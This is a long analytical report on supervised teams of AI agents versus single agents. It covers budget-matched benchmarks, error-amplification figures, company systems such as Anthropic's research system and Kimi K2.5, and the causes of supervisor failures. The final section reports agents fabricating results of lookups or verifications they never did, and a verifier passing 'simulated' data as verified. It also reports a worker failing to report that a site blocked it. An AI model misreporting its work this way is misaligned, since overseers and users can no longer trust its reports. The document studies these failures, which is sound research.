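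PlanCraft is a set of crafting puzzles from the game Minecraft. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials into the crafting grid and makes the item. The supervisor gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs hardly needed a worker, but each one still required messages and reasoning. Every move also changes the inventory, so the workers can't make moves in parallel.

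Four workers can handle the retailer's 200 separate refund requests in parallel, but the steps of a single refund have to happen in order. By this reasoning, a supervisor should assign each refund to one worker rather than split it among several.

The two software results come from small samples. Each of the nine models attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark, which gives 180 attempts per design on each benchmark. On software issues, the supervised teams solved 91 tasks and the single agents solved 94, which is no real difference. On terminal tasks, the teams solved 12 fewer (50 compared with 62), and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for seven of those 12.

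Agents that discussed the task among themselves did better than a supervised team on web browsing, office tasks and planning, and slightly worse on financial analysis. Compared with a single agent, they did 9.2% better on web browsing, 5.7% better on office tasks and 74.5% better on financial analysis, but 41.4% worse on planning. Every other kind of team also did much worse than a single agent on planning.

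Adding workers helped only up to a point. In a test with up to nine agents, results with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven, and supervised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents gained little beyond five. Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web browsing task. Teams with a weak supervisor and strong workers scored two to five percentage points higher than teams with a strong supervisor and weak workers. This small difference appeared with all three companies' models. Mixed teams under a supervisor scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model.

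### How equal were the budgets?

Overall, the supervised teams succeeded in 46.3% of trials and the single agents in 46.6%. The teams took an average of 27.7 reasoning steps per trial, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the extra steps relative to a single agent:

(27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 2.85, or 285%.

The paper also reports 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens for the supervised teams and 67.7 for the single agents. Only the ratio between these figures is meaningful, because a trial that takes thousands of tokens can't produce dozens of successes per 1,000. The ratio implies that the supervised teams used about three times as many tokens per success. This is hard to reconcile with equal budgets, because two systems that succeed equally often on the same number of tokens must have the same number of successes per token.

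The settings also allowed the teams more steps. A single agent could take at most ten, while three workers with three steps each in each of five rounds could take 45 in total, not counting the supervisor's. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) also point out that the study reports equal token budgets as an average and describes no token limit for each run.

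The comparison may therefore favor the supervisor. If so, the supervisor would lose overall on a strictly equal budget instead of tying, and some of its gain on financial analysis may come from the extra steps rather than from dividing the work.

### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 mean

In the first version of the paper, Kim and colleagues defined error amplification as a team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. They reported 17.2 for teams of independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a supervisor. In a January 2026 Google blog post, they described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and said that a supervisor "contained" it.

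These amplification figures cannot be ratios of failure rates. The single agents failed in 53.4% of trials, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1/0.534, or 1.87, which is below both 4.4 and 17.2.

The revised version calls the two figures trace-level error amplification. They are estimates, from the tokens in the execution logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues now give a separate figure for task-level error amplification, which is the ratio of failure rates:

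task-level amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate).

They put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates imply somewhat lower values for most designs:

| Design | Success rate | Trace-level amplification | Task-level amplification implied by the success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
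| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The averaging method does not fully explain the discrepancy. Averaging the ratios for each benchmark gives about 1.06 for supervised teams, still below 1.1. The overall success rates also appear to be left over from the first version, since they match the averages of the original four benchmarks. Including the two software benchmarks gives ratios of about 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for supervised teams. In all of these calculations, a supervised team fails about as often as a single agent, and independent agents fail somewhat more often.

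The contrast between 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a supervised team is also weak evidence that supervisors limit the spread of errors. Independent agents don't check each other's work, so the contrast shows only that a supervisor is better than no checking. A company deciding whether to replace one agent with a supervised team needs to compare the team with the single agent, whose trace-level amplification is 1 by definition.

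Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict a system's success rate in the revised analysis (p = 0.658, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). In the first version, amplification seemed to do more harm on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but this effect was no longer significant once the analysis included six benchmarks (p = 0.332). Higher amplification was still associated with lower success on tasks that single agents did well (p = 0.022). This association is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues assigned each design a single amplification value for all benchmarks, so the analysis can't easily separate amplification from other differences between the designs.

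### Which errors the supervisor reduced

Kim and colleagues also counted specific kinds of error, which is better evidence of what a supervisor catches:

| Kind of error | Baseline | With a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out facts established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 8.3% |
| Contradicting itself or its premises | 12.3–18.7% | 9.1% |
| Numerical errors that build up over several steps | 20.9–24.1% | 18.3% |
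| Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents | None | 1.8% |

Errors of omitted context fell the most, by 66.8% according to Kim and colleagues. That figure roughly matches the drop from the top of the baseline range, while the drop from the bottom is just under half. A supervisor is well placed to prevent these errors because it combines all the workers' results and can restore a fact that one of them left out. It has no such advantage with a wrong calculation, which it can catch only by checking the arithmetic.

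More communication did not always reduce errors further. In the hybrid design, where workers could also message one another, coordination failures rose to 12.4% and numerical errors were more common than in the baseline.

On average, the three designs in which agents check one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. Independent agents made 4.6% more errors than a single agent, far less than a 17.2-fold increase.

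Fewer factual errors did not raise the overall success rate. A team can run out of steps before it finishes, or its supervisor can spoil correct work, as in the formula in the previous section.

### Does coordination stop paying above 45%?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer failures to prevent, while the coordination overhead stays the same. But the evidence for the threshold is weaker than the paper suggests.

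The figure comes from a regression that predicts a system's success rate from 19 terms. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is

a + b × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. Yang and Shi give the published estimates as a = 0.040 and b = −0.236. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, slightly above the average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

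The estimate of b has a p-value of 0.004 before correction, but each of Kim and colleagues' two corrections raises it above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The first accounts for the fact that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. It raises p to 0.105. The second, a separate correction for testing 19 terms at once, raises p to 0.084.

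Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the threshold their most robust finding, because single-agent success by itself remains significant under both corrections (p = 0.004 and p = 0.018). That result means all designs tend to do better on tasks where a single agent does well, but it doesn't show whether adding agents helps.

In 15 of 16 cases on the two software benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would beat a single agent. Each case compared the single agent with the highest-scoring of the four team designs. With 20 tasks per design, each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points, so the highest of four will often be high by luck. A company also has to choose a design before it knows which one will do best.

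The per-model results allow a fairer test of supervisors alone:

| Single agent's success rate | Supervisor did better | Tied | Supervisor did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Exactly 45% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 45% | 0 | 0 | 8 |

All of the threshold's predictions of a loss were correct, but only about half of its predictions of a gain were. Benchmark averages show the same weakness. Single agents succeeded on 35% of the financial tasks and 34% of the terminal tasks, yet a supervisor improved the financial results by 80.8% and worsened the terminal results by 19.2%.

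Chance can also produce this pattern. Suppose a single agent and a team would both succeed on 45% of tasks in the long run. On a sample of 20 tasks, the single agent might get 12 right by luck, and the team would then probably seem to do worse. If the single agent got only six right, the team would probably seem to do better. Yang and Shi show that when researchers plot a team's gain against the single agent's measured score, the slope tends toward

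λβ − (1 − λ),

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. If λ is 0.9 and the true slope is zero, the plot still shows a slope of −0.1.

Yang and Shi also simulated the 16-case test. The threshold was right in about 60% of cases when they assumed that a single agent's ability had no effect on the gain, and in about 74% when they assumed a substantial effect. A score of 15 out of 16 was unusual in both sets of simulations, occurring in 1% and 4% of them respectively.

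Kim and colleagues' other explanations have similar problems. They argue that coordination hurts performance especially on tasks with many tools, but it did little harm on the office tasks, which had 16 tools, and the most harm on the planning tasks, which had four. This effect is also no longer statistically significant after allowing for the small number of benchmarks (p = 0.205). Their complexity score, which partly reflects how far each step depends on earlier ones, is almost the same for financial analysis (0.407), terminal tasks (0.414) and planning (0.419). They also adjusted the score to fit the teams' results, so it can't independently explain those results.

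The best guide to whether a supervisor helps still seems to be whether the work divides into parallel parts. But the study's evidence for this comes mainly from comparing two benchmarks, and it does not provide a reliable number for predicting the result on a new task.

### A test in customer service

Yang and Shi tested the 45% threshold on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. τ²-bench has airline, retail and telecom tasks, and a language model plays the customer. On the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools and must help repair a device.

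The team consisted of a supervisor that planned and talked to the customer, a worker that used the database, and another worker that advised on company policy. The three shared one allowance of output tokens per conversation. The researchers set it at four times the number of tokens that was enough for three quarters of the single agent's conversations. The single agent had no limit, but in the runs used to set the allowance, none of its conversations used more than that allowance.

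The supervised team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task type that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. On average, its success rate was 30.5 percentage points lower. It also cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much, including the cost of simulating the customer.

The threshold predicted a gain in only two of the 13 combinations, both on telecom tasks, and the team lost in both. A third combination was too close to 45% to tell. Yang and Shi gave these three additional tests, including one of a single agent that planned and reviewed each action under the same token limit as the team:

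| Model and task | Single agent | Single agent with planning and review | Team with limit | Team without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, telecom | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 44.0% |

Without a limit, the Gemini team caught up with the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. A single agent with added planning and review did not clearly outperform the ordinary single agent, but it did better than the team with the same limit on both telecom tasks. The team's loss therefore probably came from dividing the work rather than from planning and review.

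About a third of the team's conversations (666 of 1,950) ended because the team ran out of tokens, and these account for 74% of the overall loss. The team also failed to make a required change in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for the single agent. Yang and Shi had expected the main benefit of a team to be fewer wrongful changes to the database, such as a refund that the policy forbids. The single agent had 55 failures of this kind and the team had 43, a difference small enough to be chance.

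However, a serious design fault kept the supervisor from seeing the definitions of the tools its worker used, so it sometimes ordered actions that did not exist or left out necessary details. The worker exactly followed only 25% of the supervisor's orders to change the database, below the 90% that the researchers had required in advance. Showing the supervisor the definitions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but the researchers did not repeat the main experiment with the correction. The results are therefore strong evidence against this team and weaker evidence against supervisors in customer service generally.

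The test was also inconclusive about whether teams help less as single agents improve. To avoid the statistical problem with the 45% threshold, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability by its scores on the other two types of task. They estimated that the team's gain fell by 0.41 points for each additional point of ability, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from a fall of 1.51 to a rise of 0.68.

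The results also depended on which model played the simulated customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead of GPT-5.2, the GPT-5-nano team scored 10 points higher than the single agent on airline tasks. This was the only clear gain for a team among the study's many comparisons.

### Newer models and other kinds of budget

Newer models have since surpassed those in Kim and colleagues' main experiment, and 4,800 reasoning tokens is a small budget. In Yang and Shi's test, GPT-5-mini working alone averaged 14,000 to 26,000 written tokens per conversation, depending on the type of task.

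Kim and colleagues also ran three newer models on the web browsing task. A supervisor raised the success rate from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 44% with Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3 Flash. The gains were larger for the models that did worse alone, as the threshold would suggest. The regression predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, but it was best for none of them. In the main experiment, the regression had identified the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but that accuracy may not carry over to new models and tasks.

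Other comparisons with fixed budgets mostly favor single agents, according to Yang and Shi's review. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both arrangements the same number of thinking tokens on multi-step reasoning questions, and the single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than asking one model five times and taking the most common answer, even when the team cost up to ten times as much.

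*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why teams help in some conditions and fail in others. Its evidence comes largely from published results such as Kim and colleagues', so it doesn't independently confirm them.

With current models, spending more on one agent can be an alternative to adding more agents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams under a lead agent on a coding benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, but the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

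Teams do better in some tests that hold something other than tokens equal. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had agents share their findings in a common folder, without a supervisor. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a communicating team matched the success rate of a group of separate agents four times its size. In a contest to compress an image classifier, four communicating agents reached 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents. But Park and colleagues warn that separate agents may do better when computing power is limited or the agents have no clear measure of progress. In the refund task, agents have no similar breakthroughs to share, because solving one customer's request rarely helps with the next.

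*Agensh* (2026) instead gave every team the same six hours. With GPT-5.6 Sol on five long programming tasks, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128 self-organizing agents. On one task, 1,024 agents passed 55.1%, compared with 50.9% for 128 and 33.9% for one. A team of 128 can use up to 128 times as many agent-hours as a single agent in six hours, so these gains may be worthwhile when time is short, even if one agent would make better use of a fixed number of tokens.

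## What do companies gain from supervised teams of agents, and what do they pay?

A supervised team and a single agent succeed about equally often on average when they have similar token budgets. But companies can give a team several times as many tokens so that it gets through more work than one agent could, or finishes sooner.

Suppose one attempt by a single agent costs C and succeeds with probability p, while an attempt by a team costs m times as much and succeeds with probability q. If a correct result is worth V and the time saved is worth T, the team pays when

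(q − p) × V + T > (m − 1) × C.

Suppose an agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a team costs $7.50 and succeeds 60% of the time. If speed doesn't matter, the team is worth the extra $5.50 only when a correct result is worth more than $55. A list that would take an analyst a day to compile is worth well over that, but a routine refund, which takes a clerk six minutes, is worth less.

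### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the supervisor-worker system behind Claude's research feature. When a user asks a question, the system works as follows:

1. The supervisor, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, plans the research and saves the plan to memory. It needs the saved copy because the system truncates its context (the text a model can take into account at once) beyond 200,000 tokens.
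2. The supervisor creates workers, usually three to five at a time. It gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task.
3. Each worker searches in its own separate context. After each result it looks for gaps and adjusts its next query, and at the end it returns condensed findings.
4. The supervisor combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it changes its strategy or creates more workers.
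5. A citation agent goes through the report and the documents and finds the passages that support the claims.

The last step ties claims to sources, but an accurate citation can still point to a poor source. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions tended to choose content farms (websites written to rank highly in search results) over lower-ranked academic papers. Anthropic then added advice on source quality to the prompts.

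On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers supervised by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic gives no absolute scores, so this could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its workers and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

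The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. This fits the equal-budget results and suggests that the 90.2% gain came as much from the extra tokens as from dividing the work. Separate contexts still matter, because a single agent can fill its context window before using that many tokens.

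Switching to a better model can be an alternative to using more tokens. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

Anthropic also reports that working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. The supervisor ran several workers at once, and each worker used several tools at once, so this figure combines the effects of both changes. A single agent could also use several tools at once. The supervisor can't redirect workers while they run, and it waits for every worker in a batch to finish, so one slow search can hold up the whole system.

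Early versions of Anthropic's system did a lot of unnecessary work. Some created 50 workers for a simple question. When the supervisor gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker studied the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then added rules to the prompts: one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

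Anthropic judged teams a poor fit for tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work. It included most coding tasks in this group because they have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel.

### Cognition's argument for a single agent

The day before Anthropic's post appeared, Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that developers should avoid such teams by default. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

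In Yan's example, a supervisor has to build a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one worker for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird the player can move up and down. The first worker misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The supervisor then has to combine two pieces that don't fit together.

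Sending both workers the original request doesn't fully solve this, because the supervisor may have learned important details from a long conversation or from its own tool calls. So Yan's first principle is that agents should share their full histories, not just single messages. But even with the full history, two workers who can't see each other's current work may choose different visual styles. Yan's second principle is that every action carries implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions produce bad results.

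The simplest design that follows both principles is one agent with one continuous context. For tasks too long to fit in that context, Yan suggests a second model that compresses the history into key events and decisions. Yan supports these claims with examples from practice but gives no measurements.

Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest, because Anthropic was describing research agents and Cognition was describing coding agents. Research agents mostly read, so if two of them read the same page, the company wastes some tokens. But coding agents write code, and the product can break if two of them make different assumptions.

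Cognition has since begun to sell teams itself. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduces a version in which a main Devin divides a task, assigns the pieces to other Devins, monitors them, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. Each worker has its own virtual machine and tests its own changes. Cognition argues that when one agent handles too much in a single session, its context fills up and the quality of each subtask suffers. This differs from Yan's position in 2025, when he recommended a long continuous context.

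*Multi-Agents* (Yan, April 2026) reported that the original objection still held for groups of agents that write in parallel. Teams worked best when one agent did the writing and the others contributed advice or review. Managed Devins do not fully follow this pattern, since several of them write code, and Yan acknowledges that making their work coherent took more effort than expected. Supervisors gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well and wrongly assumed that workers could see the same information they could. Workers did not pass on discoveries that other workers needed.

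Yan gives figures for one arrangement, a reviewer that starts with an empty context and reads only the code changes, looking up anything else it needs. It finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, about 58% of them severe. Yan thinks that the same model can review its own work well because the reviewer doesn't have hours of accumulated text or the user's mistaken instructions in its context. Yan doesn't report how many bugs the reviewer misses or how many of its warnings are false. Both numbers would be useful because models tend to share errors.

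Cognition also tried to save money by having a small, fast model, SWE-1.5, do the work and consult a larger one when it got stuck. SWE-1.5 was too weak to consult the larger model at the right times or about the right things. The arrangement worked better with two strong models, which could each take the subtasks they were best at, but this pairing saves less money.

### Kimi's trained supervisor

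Most supervisors are general-purpose models that follow a prompt, but Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model specifically to supervise. The Kimi Team explains in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that the training changed only the supervisor, because it would have been hard to tell which workers to reward when a correct final answer doesn't prove that every worker did well.

The supervisor's reward had three parts:

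reward = λ₁ × (workers created) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result).

The first part keeps the supervisor from falling back on doing everything one step at a time, and the second keeps it from creating many workers with nothing useful to do. The Kimi Team gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only the result counted.

The training also limited *critical steps*, which count the supervisor's steps plus those of the slowest worker in each stage. If the supervisor takes one step and three workers then take 4, 6 and 10, the stage has 11 critical steps, although the agents took 21 in total. This measures waiting time but leaves out the cost of the other workers' steps, so a system trained this way will tend to use more tokens to save time.

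On BrowseComp, the team scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. However, a single agent that discarded its accumulated history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the team, so most of the gain did not require a team. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from the web, the team scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster, with larger speedups at higher target scores.

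The K2.5 system could run up to 100 workers and 1,500 steps. Its successor, K2.6, can run up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps, or about 13 steps per worker, according to the Kimi team's announcement. In one demonstration, 100 workers matched a person's CV with 100 jobs in California and wrote a customized résumé for each. On BrowseComp, a team of K2.6 agents scored 86.3% and a single agent that managed its context scored 83.2%. This 3.1-point lead is small, and about the same as the K2.5 team's.

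All these results come from the company's own tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained supervisor, but treats the numbers of workers and steps as figures that the company reported and nobody has independently reproduced.

K2.5 did much worse in an outside test. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had ten models supervise workers from a shared pool on 400 problems of eight kinds. The supervisors could not use tools or answer the questions themselves. K2.5 came ninth with an average score of 33, and GPT-5.4 came first with 50. K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. K2.5 had learned to supervise in a different system with its own workers, which may explain part of its low rank. If so, a supervisor's skill may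 not transfer when a company replaces the workers.

More spending did not reliably improve results in SwarmBench either. Performance generally rose with cost on mathematics and on downloading batches of files, but not on five of the other six kinds of task, which included web research and writing long surveys. A language model graded the supervisors' work and scored them lowest on combining the workers' results. The test is weak evidence on whether teams outperform single agents, because the single agents were mostly smaller models than the supervisors. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model tested in both roles, averaged 33 as a supervisor and 24 alone. But as a supervisor it could also use other companies' models, and it was still worse at downloading files than when it worked alone.

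### The search by 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did nearly 20,000 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent more than two years.

The agents' share of the credit for the discovery is disputed. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic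 replied that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team can't read them, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times (2026) reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

If people chose where to look, the case shows that a large team of agents can search quickly under expert direction, but not that agents can direct the search themselves. The dispute is mostly about credit. If the two findings match, the Copenhagen work makes it more likely that the pattern is real. Other researchers can look for the same DNA sequences in the databases, but the enzymes' function was still unknown as of early October, and finding it takes laboratory work.

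### Large coding projects

Large groups of agents have also built software, even though Anthropic judged in 2025 that most coding was a poor fit for teams. Yan lists three well-known demonstrations: a web browser of 200,000 lines, a C compiler of 100,000 lines, and more than 10,000 rounds of improvements to a program that trains language models. All three had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. For example, anyone can test a compiler by using it on existing programs and checking whether they run correctly.

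Moving an existing program to another programming language has a similar advantage, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. An engineer supervising agents that rewrite 500,000 lines of code would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to read the original once at 1,000 lines an hour. Tests that run the program from the outside can check either version much faster. When a test fails, an agent can correct the code and try again without asking anyone. The tests still miss any behavior that nobody thought to test, and the new program can pass them all while running slower or using more memory.

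Yan does not compare any of the three demonstrations with a single agent's work. The demonstrations suggest that many agents can complete such projects, but not that a team does so better or more cheaply than one agent.

### Where teams pay off

| Case | What can check the result | Evidence of a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Cited sources, a grading model, human testers | Company's internal test against a single agent |
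| Kimi's teams | Known answers to benchmark questions | Company's tests; a low rank in an outside test of supervisors |
| Search by 950 agents | The DNA databases, then laboratory work | Company's announcement; the agents' independence is disputed |
| Browser and compiler demonstrations | A simple test of success | Yan's brief description, with no comparison |

The clearest successes tend to involve work that is easy to check. Yan notes that other well-known demonstrations also had a simple test of success. In these, many agents built a web browser of 200,000 lines and a C compiler of 100,000 lines, or ran more than 10,000 rounds of improvements to a program that trains language models. Most real software has no such test, and a company that uses a team of agents without one may get a large amount of work that nobody can judge.

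As in the equal-budget tests, the work tends to divide into independent parts, such as separate companies to look up. It often involves too much material for one agent's context, and the result is valuable or urgent enough to justify the extra tokens.

The retailer's 200 refunds meet only some of these conditions: they are independent and easy to check. If a refund takes an agent two minutes, one agent finishes all 200 in under seven hours, and ten agents finish in 40 minutes for about the same number of tokens. But each refund fits into one agent's context, and an ordinary program can assign the requests, so the retailer could get nearly all of this speedup without paying for a supervisor agent.

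## Why does a poorly designed supervisor fail to stop errors?

To stop an error, a supervisor has to give correct instructions, see evidence that something is wrong, draw the right conclusion, and then remove the error or end the run. A poorly designed supervisor can fail at any of these steps. Logs of failed runs show that the evidence was usually available but the agents did not use it.

### Tracing an error to its source

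The usual starting point for studying these failures is the taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six annotators studied logs from seven open-source systems and sorted the problems into 14 types in three categories. In the April 2025 version, 41.8% of the problems were specification issues, such as an agent ignoring its role or not knowing when to stop. Another 36.9% arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or ignored what another had told it. The remaining 21.3% were verification problems, such as a missing or incorrect check. Three annotators who labeled the same 15 logs agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

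Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone will not solve these problems, because even an organization of skilled people can fail badly if its structure is flawed. But a label such as "incorrect verification" describes a symptom, not where the error came from or what the checker should have looked at.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs were attempts to answer questions that required research. For each run, a separate copy of Claude read the full log and recorded where the earliest error that led to the failure entered, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it, whether any agent noticed, and how the system responded.

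The median error entered 18% of the way through a run. In 42% of runs, the error was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In 26%, it was a fabrication, such as an agent reporting the result of a lookup or verification it had not done. In another 11%, the error began when an agent misread or dropped something it had observed.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), a message or tool result contradicted the error before the run failed. An agent acted on this evidence in only seven of those 68 runs. In another 60 (88%), an agent either received the evidence and never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one of these 60, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

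These figures do not show how often agents ignore contradicting evidence overall, because the sample excluded successful runs, and a run is more likely to succeed when the agent uses the evidence to correct its error. Human checking of the annotations was also limited. People had previously marked the step they considered decisive in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it in 59% of those. Some disagreement is expected, because an error can enter a plan well before the step where it does decisive damage. The researchers checked by hand the 11 runs in which Claude placed the start after the marked step, but they report no wider human check.

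### Two supervisors that fail differently

Two systems account for 88 of the 95 runs. In Magentic-One, a supervisor directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. It keeps a running record, called a progress ledger, of whether the team is advancing. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a new group of agents with expert roles for each question.

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
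|---|---|---|
| Failed runs studied | 29 | 59 |
| Error entered before work began | 0% | 20% |
| Error was a fabrication | 7% | 39% |
| Log contradicted the error | 90% | 64% |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| Median steps from error to final failure | 18 | 5 |

Magentic-One's supervisor often detected that the team was repeating itself without making progress, but did not correct the belief that caused the repetition. CaptainAgent's manager sometimes gave its group the wrong task. The table compares only failures, so it doesn't show which system is better. Magentic-One's runs were also much longer, with a median of 33 steps compared with 9 for CaptainAgent, so contradicting evidence had more time to appear.

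### Wrong instructions sent to every worker

In 12 of the 59 CaptainAgent failures, the error occurred before the group started work. In ten of these, the manager gave the agents a garbled task or a different one, so they never received the user's question and could fail even if they did their work perfectly.

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) show how a supervisor can introduce errors. They asked four models for simple facts, such as the publication years of five books. Each model either searched the web itself or acted as a supervisor that had to pass each item to a worker, a fresh copy of the same model with a search tool. On facts from before the models' training data ended, both arrangements were right about 77% of the time. On newer facts, the single agents were right 75% of the time and the supervised teams 66%, even though the teams could run up to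 twice as many searches.

One of the newer items was a book called *The Calamity Club*. The supervisor did not recognize the title, treated it as a film, and told its worker to find the release year of the most notable film with that name. A single agent can make the same wrong guess, but it sees the search results itself and can correct the guess. The worker had only the supervisor's instruction, which did not mention a book.

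Each instruction in this test affected one answer, but an instruction to a whole team can affect all of the team's answers. Suppose the retailer's supervisor tells its four workers that customers have 14 days to return goods, when the policy allows 30. All four will refuse valid requests. If the supervisor then checks their decisions against its own instruction, every refusal will look correct. The supervisor formula includes this risk as a separate term, *b*, because checking individual workers doesn't reduce it.

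Supervisors also misjudge what each agent needs to know. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) is a benchmark of how well models write instructions for other agents. In one of its systems, one group of agents writes a plan file and another writes a solution file. Some models gave each group the instructions for the other's file. Other models wrote clear instructions but left out background the worker needed.

Software can catch some of these mistakes. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examined 944 problems reported by people who build or use such systems, and found that orchestration and execution problems were the most common. In one case, a manager agent sent a structured record to a tool that accepted only plain text. A format check can detect that mismatch, but it can't tell whether "14 days" or "30 days"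 is the correct value.

### Reports in place of evidence

Many supervisors receive only their workers' reports. This keeps the supervisor's context short, which is one of the main reasons to use workers, but it also hides how a worker reached its answer and what went wrong on the way.

In Stojanovska and colleagues' test, a supervisor told a worker to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated access, so the worker could not open the page, but the worker did not report this. The supervisor sent more requests, which failed for the same reason.

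A supervisor without the evidence may also reject a correct answer. When a worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, the supervisor misremembered the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." The search results would have settled the matter, but the supervisor had only the worker's answer and its own memory. *DynaFlow* (2026), which presents a method for training supervisors, describes similar failures on difficult science questions, where correct intermediate results were lost or overruled during verification and the final synthesis.

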